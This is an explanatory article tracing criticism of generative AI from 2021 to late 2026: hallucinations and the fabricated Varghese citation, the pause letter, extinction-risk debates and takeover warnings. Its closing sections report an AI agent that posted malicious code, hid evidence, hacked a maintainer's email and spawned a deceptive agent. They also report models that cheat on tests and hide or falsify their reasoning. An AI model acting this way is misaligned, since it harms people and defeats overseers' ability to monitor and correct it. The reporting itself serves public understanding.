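# How objections to generative AI have changed since 2023

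## What people object to in generative AI, and what they objected to before ChatGPT

Generative AI is software that learns from large collections of human work and produces new text, images, sound, video or code on request. The American company OpenAI turned it into a mass product in November 2022, when it released the chatbot ChatGPT. Since then, people have objected that chatbots state falsehoods, developers used other people's work without asking, employers may cut jobs, careless machine-made material crowds out the rest, and data centres use a lot of power. Researchers had published most of these objections before ChatGPT existed, which makes it harder to check the common story that accuracy complaints came first and the others later.

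A chatbot uses a large language model, a system that developers train to predict the next piece of text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines language models as systems that estimate how likely each possible token (a character, word or other string) is in a given context. *Breaking news in NLP* (Bouscarrat, 2021), a set of seminar slides, illustrates this with the sentence "Do not miss our … tomorrow!" A model might give "session" a probability of 3 per cent, "sale" 2.5 per cent and "webinar" 1 per cent, with the remainder spread over the other words that could fit. To write an answer, the chatbot picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text.

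Those probabilities come from training, in which software runs the model over an enormous body of text (the training data) and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to give higher probabilities to the words that actually came next. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of text. Chatbot makers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

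A language model can assign a high probability to a false sentence even if its training data contain only true ones. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a report mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, gives the example of training data that include "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". A model may still assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", because it resembles the sentences in the data. A false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

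When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, GPT-3 had already been available for two years, mostly to programmers and researchers. ChatGPT offered a model on a free web page, so a teacher or a lawyer could try it without writing code, and could also be misled by it. Half of US adults now use a chatbot, more than double the share in 2023, according to Pew Research Center figures in an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). More of them expect AI to harm them than to help them. The article also links higher adoption to more negative views, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the dislike.

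### Two kinds of objection

An objection to performance is a complaint that the system does its task badly. Weidinger and colleagues give an invented example in which a chatbot wrongly tells a user that people in the UK drive on the right. An objection to effects is a complaint about what follows from using the system, and it can stand even if the system does its task well. The same report describes a model that produces songs or stories different enough from an author's work to avoid infringing copyright, but similar enough to take the author's buyers. This objection gets stronger as the model gets better at imitating the author.

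The two complaints need different evidence. To check the first, a tester can ask the chatbot questions with known answers and count the errors, and a better model can resolve the complaint. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that being testable strengthens such complaints, because whether a product works is often easier to measure than its other harms and so harder to dismiss. To measure the author's lost sales, a researcher would need earnings from before and after the model's release, plus an estimate of what they would have been without it. Sales data can't settle the moral question of whether the author had any claim to those buyers.

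Better performance can also make an effect worse. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is right 99 per cent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on the more accurate model and stop checking its answers. They base this on how people might plausibly behave, not on measurements. If they are right, a falling error rate addresses the objection that models make mistakes but strengthens the objection that people trust them too much.

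Many people make both kinds of complaint at once. In a November blog post, *The case against generative AI*, Lyman (2026) gives more than fifty reasons to reject the technology. They include constant misinformation and exaggerated claims about its abilities, as well as stolen labour and the price of consumer electronics.

A 2026 essay in The Philosophical Salon treats this sort of combination as a contradiction. It criticizes *The AI Con* (2025), in which Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of the Stochastic Parrots paper, and Alex Hanna argue that language models do not work, while also documenting translators and illustrators who have lost commissions to them. The essay argues that these claims "require incompatible premises", because nobody would want the output if it were truly garbage.

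That last step is wrong as a general rule. The person who chooses a system is often not the person who suffers from its mistakes, and a client may knowingly accept a worse translation because it costs less. Organisations also keep systems that fail. Raji and colleagues cite a Michigan program that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and a facial recognition pilot that New York's transit authority continued despite a reported error rate of 100 per cent. Neither system was generative, but both show that a system can fail to work and still do damage.

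The essay has a much better case against the extreme version of the performance objection. According to the essay, Bender said in a 2024 lecture that when a language model is correct, it is correct by pure chance. That claim is untenable, because a tool that was right only by chance would do no better on easy questions than on hard ones, and anyone who uses a chatbot regularly can see that it does. Willison (2023) had already warned in an online post that December that critics who call AI useless lose credibility with people whose own experience contradicts them. It is more defensible to make the modest claim that the systems work well enough to sell but can still fail badly enough to hurt someone.

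### What critics had published by 2021

The best-known early criticism is the Stochastic Parrots paper. Timnit Gebru, one of its lead authors, co-led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020 Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She refused without further discussion of the request, and left in December. Google called her departure a resignation, but Gebru said she was fired. The dispute drew protests and press coverage months before the paper appeared in March 2021.

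"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" considers whether language models can be too big, and begins with their environmental impact. It cites an earlier study, which estimated that training one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for an average person. That figure is easy to misuse because it includes an automated search through many possible designs. A single training run for the basic version of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues cared at least as much about who is harmed. They asked whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, to suffer the effects of ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. They also noted that running a model for the public might in the long run use far more energy than training it.

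The paper's second complaint was that training data taken from the internet, even in very large amounts, is not a representative sample of people. OpenAI collected the data for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links from the discussion site Reddit. A 2016 survey had found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Cleaning the data distorted it further. The makers of one widely used collection removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, and so probably removed many pages by and for gay and transgender people. The paper used the term "documentation debt" for the larger problem, in which developers gather more text than anyone has described, until there is too much to describe afterwards. It recommended collecting only as much as the budget for documentation allows.

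The paper's case against the data is about whose views they contain and whether anyone can inspect them, rather than permission and payment, which later became the main complaint of writers and artists.

Models learn bias from their training data. Studies that the paper cites found that BERT linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that GPT-3 could produce abusive sentences from harmless prompts. This objection doesn't fit neatly under performance or effects. A model that repeats the bias in its training text has performed well if its task is to reproduce patterns in that text, but badly if its task is to write something fit to publish. Much of the argument about bias is about which of these tasks the model is supposed to be doing.

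The title comes from the fourth complaint, that language models produce fluent text without understanding it. The argument is roughly that language pairs forms (sounds, letters) with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms. A model can therefore learn which forms go together but has no access to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning out of habit, because until now there has nearly always been a person behind the words. On this view the model is a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper warns that such text enters conversations with nobody accountable for its truth. Its example is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned "good morning" into "attack them".

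Later research has challenged the claim about understanding. Researchers trained a small model only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match. So a system trained only on form can build some model of what the form describes, at least in a toy setting. How far this applies to ordinary language is disputed. The point about accountability is stronger because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the model, and even a correct answer from a chatbot has no accountable author.

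Even *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, a critical reply to the paper from January 2021, accepts part of this. It agrees that nobody can explain in human terms how these models arrive at their output, and that users who don't know the models' limits will easily mistake coherence for truth.

Other inventories followed within the year. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), published in August, covered large models from their technical basis to their consequences for society. The DeepMind report, published in December, listed 21 risks and is more useful here because it marks each one as "observed" or "anticipated". The observed risks included false information and environmental harm, such as the use of fresh water to cool data centres. The anticipated risks included job losses, damage to the creative economy, and users relying too heavily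 on a chatbot that seemed human. The report describes mass unemployment as unlikely in the short to medium term and gives more weight to the risk that people will end up in narrow, poorly paid jobs checking a machine's output for errors.

Those labels suggest that people complained about falsehoods first because they could see them first. That would explain only part of the later sequence. Environmental harm was labelled "observed" in 2021, but the big public quarrels over data centres came years later.

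Most of the later complaints predate ChatGPT, but after its release different people made them and more people heard them. The critics of 2021 were largely linguists and computer scientists, who addressed their recommendations to colleagues. Among the wider public, some Americans named lost jobs as a worry in a Pew survey that year, and illustrators were protesting against image generators in 2022, but few people had a chatbot of their own.

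### The usual account

In the usual account, critics in 2023 said that the systems got things wrong. As the systems improved, that complaint lost its force, and critics turned to whose work the developers had used, whose jobs were at risk and how much poor material was piling up. The essay in The Philosophical Salon gives the first half of this account when it declares that the phase of denying that language models work is over. Less friendly versions accuse critics of moving the goalposts, which means replacing an objection once it has been met, without conceding the point. The blogger chluebi, in *Clickbait title*, an undated guide to these arguments, blames both sides equally, saying that supporters and opponents swap one argument for another, along with its assumptions, but keep their original verdict.

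Critics were already objecting to AI's effects before ChatGPT, so they did not invent those objections after losing the argument about its performance. Specialists may even have paid more attention to effects than to performance. Five months before ChatGPT, Raji and colleagues complained that scholars and policymakers worried about the ethics of AI systems while taking for granted that the systems worked. They supported this with 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology had caused harm by failing. Because they selected the cases for failure, the collection can't show how common failure was, and few of the systems were chatbots.

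A weaker claim is still worth testing, which is that complaints about accuracy were the most prominent in 2023 and that complaints about authorship, labour and quality later overtook them. This claim is about shares of public attention, so it could be true even if no individual critic changed their mind, because different people had joined the argument. Quotations from well-known critics therefore can't settle it. Surveys that repeat the same question over several years are better evidence, as are counts over large bodies of text. Each period below follows one objection from its rise to December 2026, so the periods overlap.

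## November 2022 to the end of 2023: complaints that chatbots state falsehoods

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the company itself warned that the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" (OpenAI, 2022). Over the next seven months, that fault led a large programming site to ban ChatGPT's answers and cost two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000. Google's first advert for a rival chatbot also contained a false answer.

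### How a chatbot invents a court case

The lawyers' case is a well-documented example of an invented source because the judge checked it piece by piece. Their client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the two-year time limit. According to the judge's opinion, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (Castel, 2023), Schwartz told ChatGPT to "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and then asked for more. ChatGPT's answers included Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), a case that does not exist. The citation points to page 1339 in volume 925 of a series of law reports, and to a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

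A language model builds such a citation piece by piece. After a request for airline cases, a case name is likely to come next, so the model produces a surname, "v." and an airline. Many surnames would fit about equally well, and the model picks one. A volume number, a law report, a page, a court and a year often follow a case name, so the model supplies those too. Each piece is likely given the pieces before it, but nothing in the process checks whether the citation refers to a real case. The model also rarely stops halfway. As Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, people seldom break off a text to write that they have no idea after all, so a model trained on their writing gives that continuation a low probability.

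The fake therefore looked like a real case. Castel found that the page number belonged to a real 2019 decision by a different court, and the docket number to an unrelated case in the Eleventh Circuit. Two of the three judges named in the fake did sit on the Eleventh Circuit. When Schwartz later asked whether Varghese was real, ChatGPT answered that it "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in the main legal databases. ChatGPT had produced both the citation and this answer by predicting likely text, without doing a search.

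Making the model a better predictor doesn't remove the problem, and for one class of facts Kalai and Vempala proved this. Their theorem concerns models that are calibrated, which means that their probabilities match real frequencies. (If a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 30 per cent of them.) Their example is a sentence about what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Nobody can work that out from other facts, so a model can only have it from the training data. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the data is a good estimate of how often a new one will be a fact that never appeared at all. A calibrated model has to leave about that much probability for lunches it has not seen. False lunches vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that probability falls on false ones. Leaving out two small correction terms,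 the result is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration

If half of the lunch reports in the training data appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it reports, even if the data contain no errors.

The theorem doesn't explain Varghese, though. Kalai and Vempala note that published references usually turn up in several places, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent them. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title. They also mention questions that have no true answer, such as a request for the names of the 15 Elves of San Salami. Schwartz may have asked such a question. Avianca's lawyers said that his side had cited no existing authority for its argument, and if none existed, the only honest reply was that no such case was known.

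OpenAI's announcement gave three reasons why further training on human judgments had not fixed the fault. This training had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. And human trainers wrote example answers from their own knowledge, which could teach a model to answer confidently even when it lacked the fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later added a fourth reason in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, so developers who tune models to score well on these tests are tuning them to guess.

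### Galactica, Stack Overflow, Bard and the lawyers

The complaint was already in the news when ChatGPT appeared. On 15 November 2022, Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientists. According to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, Meta said the model could summarise papers, solve maths problems and write encyclopaedia articles. Researchers who tried it found that it produced biased and false text, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) reports that the code stayed available and that Meta's chief AI scientist complained about the negative response.

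Meta had trained Galactica on 48 million scientific articles, which should have been better material than ordinary web pages. Galactica suggests that carefully selecting the data is not enough to prevent falsehoods, although many people assume that chatbots state falsehoods because they were trained on them. This is what one would expect from Kalai and Vempala's theorem. Galactica doesn't prove the point, since scientific articles contain mistakes too.

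Within days of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written with it. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes the moderators' explanation that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". The site was also receiving many such answers, and they were convincing enough that volunteers who knew the subject had to check each one, even though posting them took almost no effort.

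In August 2023, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) tested the moderators' claim. The paper checked ChatGPT's answers to questions from the site by hand and found more than half of them incorrect. In a user study, participants preferred the human answers overall and rated them higher, but they sometimes chose a wrong answer from ChatGPT over a human one because it was articulate and its reasoning seemed sound. These results support both parts of the moderators' claim, at least for ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

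The ban was meant to be temporary, but it was still in force after December 2025, according to Futurism's *Stack Underflow*. By then programmers were asking the site only 3,607 questions a month, down from 100,000 at the start of 2023. The article attributes the fall to programmers asking chatbots instead. If so, many of them found chatbots useful enough to replace the site, whether or not the chatbots' answers had become as reliable as the site's.

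A February 2023 advert for Google's new chatbot, Bard, showed someone asking which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. On 7 February the astrophysicist Grant Tremblay pointed out, in a post reproduced by Android Authority, that astronomers had taken the first such image in 2004 with a different telescope. The next day shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by 9 per cent, a loss of about $100 billion, according to *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (Olson, 2023).

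That headline attributes the whole loss to the mistake, which is probably too simple. The Conversation noted that Microsoft had announced at the same time that it would build ChatGPT into its Bing search engine and its office software, and that Microsoft's shares rose by 3 per cent. Investors may have been reacting to a threat to Google's search business as much as to a wrong fact about a telescope, and the share price can't show how much each contributed. Whatever the cause, millions of people who had never used a chatbot now had a simple story about one getting something wrong.

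Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca filed the brief with the invented cases on 1 March 2023. LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, but did not read any of the cases. Schwartz had used ChatGPT because his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal decisions, and he thought the chatbot was "a super search engine". He looked for the full text of Varghese and could not find it, but explained at the hearing that he "just never thought it could be made up".

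Avianca's lawyers reported on 15 March that they could not locate most of the cases. In April Judge Castel ordered copies, and LoDuca handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Castel called the legal analysis in one of them "gibberish". That excerpt began with a suit over one man's death, then became another man's complaint about missing a flight because of overbooking. Mata's lawyers admitted only on 25 May that the excerpts came from ChatGPT. On 22 June Castel imposed the $5,000 penalty and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed a fake opinion. Above the Law reported that he also dismissed Mata's suit and that the affair had reached the front page of the New York Times.

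Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, and he did not punish the lawyers for using AI. He added that things would have looked quite different if they had owned up in March. He found that LoDuca had already acted in bad faith by signing the March brief without checking any of the cases, but most of his findings concerned what the two lawyers did after others had questioned the cases. The chatbot had invented the sources, but the lawyers had also filed them unchecked and then kept defending them. Castel called the situation unprecedented, but courts soon saw many more like it.

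### Whether a chatbot can understand anything

Two widely read essays from early 2023 went beyond individual mistakes. On 9 February, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a bad photocopier in the New Yorker. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a German building firm whose Xerox machine copied a floor plan and labelled three rooms of different sizes as 14.13 square metres each. To save space, the machine had stored similar-looking patches of the page once and reused them. The errors were hard to notice because the wrong numbers were sharp rather than blurry.

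Chiang argues that a language model is like a compressed copy of the web that keeps the patterns and discards most of the exact words. When asked about something it has not kept, it fills the gap with something plausible, much as image software estimates a missing pixel from its neighbours. On this view, hallucinations are to be expected from such heavy compression. Chiang also uses the comparison to explain why people are so impressed. ChatGPT resembles a student who has understood the lesson because it rephrases web pages, whereas users would see it as a slightly better search engine if it quoted them word for word.

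Chiang raises the best objection to this himself. The most efficient way to compress a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store those, so good compression might require understanding. He answers that GPT-3 had not worked out the rules. It could nearly always add two-digit numbers, but with five digits it was right only 10 per cent of the time, apparently because it didn't carry the one. His case therefore depends on results that could change. He says he would give up the comparison if a model's output were good enough to train the next model. OpenAI was already doing a little of this, as its trainers had used a model's suggestions when they wrote the sample conversations for ChatGPT. But people chose what to keep, so this falls well short of Chiang's condition.

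The other essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), appeared in the New York Times on 8 March. In it, two linguists and a director of AI at a technology company argue that intelligence consists in explaining things. "The apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity. It covers what could and could not happen, and in their view a system that learns only which words are probable cannot produce one. They say that such a system would learn an impossible language as easily as a real one and could learn that the earth is flat as well as that it is round, and they call the resulting defects "ineradicable".

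Their linguistic example is the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". It means that nobody can reason with John, but they say that a model, by analogy with simpler sentences, may well take it to mean that John refuses to talk. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could have checked this, but the essay prints no answer from ChatGPT about the sentence. It does print a long exchange about whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable, in which the chatbot sets out both sides and declines to take one.

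Counting errors can settle whether ChatGPT gets programming questions right, but not whether it understands programming. A calculator gives correct answers without understanding anything, and a student who understands long division still gets some sums wrong. How much the count matters depends on what a critic means by understanding. Chiang asks whether a model can apply a rule to cases it has not seen, so a model that reliably added long numbers would be evidence against him. Better models can't easily refute Chomsky and colleagues, who call prediction without explanation "pseudoscience" even when it succeeds. But their argument is also of little help to someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer. In a reply that month, *Is ChatGPT a False Promise?*, Lee complained that they had not considered what these systems might teach people about humanity.

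Journalists often conflated the two claims. In January 2023, Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* said that ChatGPT doesn't "know" anything and so has no standard for judging accuracy. Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* was more precise, objecting that such systems had no mechanism for checking whether what they said was true. Its example was a chatbot explaining why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk. Engineers can add a checking mechanism without first deciding what understanding is.

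### Replies to the complaint

OpenAI replied that the errors would become rarer. In its announcement, the company promised regular updates and said that training on human feedback had greatly reduced untruthful answers compared with earlier models. In December 2022 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and said that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important, but added, as The Decoder reported, "We will work hard to improve!" He gave no rate or date for the improvement. In its list of difficulties, OpenAI acknowledged that a more cautious model also refuses questions that it could have answered. Human feedback can also reward answers that merely sound right to the people judging them, as *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) explains.

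Others replied that people get things wrong too, which Axios and Chomsky and colleagues both conceded. For example, Fortune (2023), while correcting Bard, stated that the first planet outside the solar system was discovered in 2004. That was the year of the first picture of one, and astronomers had been finding such planets since the 1990s. This reply includes no prediction that chatbots will make fewer errors. It implies that a fair test would compare chatbots with people doing the same job, and in 2023 people did better on Stack Overflow's questions. It also leaves out a difference in accountability for mistakes, since Castel could fine Schwartz and LoDuca but not ChatGPT.

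The most practical proposal was to let the chatbot look things up. Kalai and Vempala thought it was justified for a chatbot to consult a database of facts while writing an answer, even if developers built the database only from the training data. Their reasoning implies that invented references should be among the easier falsehoods to eliminate. A program can check citations against a list of real cases, which would have exposed the invented case Varghese. Early results were mixed. Microsoft had connected its new chatbot to Bing, and Fortune reported within days that its demonstration contained errors too. Researchers had also found that models asked to summarise a document sometimes added facts from elsewhere or made them up, even when told to use only the document. OpenAI reported more progress on this kind of error than on falsehoods in general, perhaps because a summary can be checked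 against the document.

Some critics thought chatbots shouldn't be used for search even if they became more accurate. VentureBeat quoted a researcher who called language models "not fit" for it, partly because they don't support information literacy, the skill of finding and judging sources for oneself. A chatbot that looks things up can also still misquote a real source. The fake Varghese opinion cited several genuine cases, including El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng, a 1999 Supreme Court decision. It attributed to that decision a passage on the purpose of an aviation treaty. The decision is easy to find, but it doesn't contain the passage.

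## 2023 to 2026: critics who call AI too weak and critics who call it too powerful

In the spring of 2023, some critics were warning that language models were becoming too capable. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Some of the best-known critics of language models opposed the letter, partly because they thought it made the technology sound more powerful than it was.

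### The pause letter and the reply

The institute wanted every major developer to join a pause that outsiders could verify. If the companies would not agree, it wanted governments to step in. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. In its letter, the institute asked whether machines should flood the news with propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, but also whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

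The argument for a pause holds that AI could be dangerous without being malicious. Developers train a model towards an objective without understanding how the model works inside, and if the objective is slightly wrong, a more competent system does more damage in pursuing it. Engineers usually release a product, see what goes wrong and repair it, but Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist who signed, feared a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". He was speaking to two MIT students for *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), which collects the views of early signatories. Others told them that competition made the problem worse, because a company that slows down alone falls behind. A joint pause would let each company be careful without losing its place.

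The letter's first footnote cited the Stochastic Parrots paper, and on 31 March the paper's listed authors replied. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they supported some of the proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing people meant claiming only that they endorsed that one sentence. This is a poor defence because the sentence was about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", one of the phrases they objected to.

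The reply, as quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, named three dangers that already existed: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. It rejected the letter's framing of giving society time to adapt and called the race towards larger models "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which people could therefore make differently. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply, also raised the practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody had said what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

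The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the most detailed case against the letter in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* matches each danger in the letter with a problem that was already visible. They responded to the institute's worry about deliberate propaganda with examples of careless use, such as the 77 financial articles that the news site CNET had drafted with an automated tool, 41 of which contained errors. On the fear that machines would take every job, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to people who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour. They matched the loss of civilisation with chatbots that leaked confidential information. A pause in training new models would not help anyone harmed by existing ones. They called the letter "criti-hype",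 criticism that repeats the seller's own claims about the product, and predicted that it would give companies a reason to keep their models secret.

These critics argued that developers and the institute exaggerated what AI could do, and that present harms should come first. The second claim doesn't depend on the first. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the letter cited, argued that AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

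### The extinction statement and the distraction argument

By 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence warning about AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and called reducing it a global priority. More than 350 people, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these systems, had signed by then, according to Goudarzi (2023).

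The sentence contained no specific demands, which made it easy to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, told Fast Company that it sounded true even to someone who thought the problem was more or less under control. He called it "a tent large enough to include me". The signatures therefore show that many experts took the risk seriously, but not how large they thought it was.

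By then critics had argued that this way of talking drew attention away from harm already happening. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, had made this argument against the March letter. In the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, she says that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". The argument assumes that attention, money and legislators' time are limited, and that extinction will take priority over any smaller problem. Wrongful arrests and discrimination in housing, two of the harms that Bender and Hanna list in Scientific American, would then go unaddressed. AI companies would benefit, because concern about a distant catastrophe doesn't require them to change the products they sell today.

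Governments certainly paid attention to the risk of extinction from AI. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article that defends taking that risk seriously, recounts that the subject reached the White House and Downing Street before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It is harder to establish whether that attention came at the expense of anything else.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms, such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT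 rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. All participants then rated possible effects of AI.

The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings for present harms also rose on the same scale, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June rise could be chance. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms. People thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, even if they had just read about catastrophes. In May, however, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and the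 larger June experiment did not reproduce it.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. A blog post on the study, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is too strong, because participants answered questions about their own opinions after reading five headlines, whereas Myers West was talking about regulation and enforcement, and Kapoor and Narayanan about resources. Testing those claims would require looking at budgets and legislative agendas over several years. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, still maintains that the movements most concerned with long-term risk receive "outsized resources", although it takes such risks seriously.

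Extinction may also attract less public attention than the argument assumes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns based on it have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about nearer harms, such as disruption to work and mental health, raised more concern.

### From "normal technology" to the warnings of November 2026

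Kapoor and Narayanan later developed their side of the dispute into a general theory. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but were nothing like a new species. The comparison is meant as a description of current AI, a prediction, and advice on how to treat it. They expect even transformative effects to come slowly because improving methods, building useful applications, and getting people to adopt them are separate steps, according to a Berkman Klein Center talk announcement, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). For example, a model that reads scans well changes little in a hospital until somebody has built it into a product and the staff have reorganised their work around it.

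By 2025 the theory that AI is a normal technology no longer depended on AI being weak, but it did depend on AI remaining controllable. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by an opponent of the theory, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection has merit, because slow adoption limits how many hospitals use a model but not what the model can do inside the company that trained it.

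Critics who call AI too powerful began to demand more. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the statement sets no time limit and requires public support. The institute's page shows 134,015 signatures for the statement and 31,810 for the letter.

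In November 2026 the warnings became more specific. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training on human ratings used for ChatGPT, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military.

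Christiano's main example came from a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When people got in its way, it hid the evidence and hacked the email of the person who maintained the code. It also created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable.

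A week later Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. He wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. Otherwise, if developers later had to slow down for safety, a rival could steal the methods and race ahead. He admitted that few people share his view. The estimate is one expert's judgement and cannot be checked against past takeovers. His argument about theft is easier to assess, because he cited recent break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic by what he called "extremely unsophisticated actors".

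Some employees of those two companies are worried too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources, who said many colleagues no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. They also said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Part of the problem is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests. As models become more capable, they also get better at cheating on the tests. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model wrote before it answered, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version.

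Because the sources are anonymous, the report can't show how common the fear is. Some of them think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic told Mills that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

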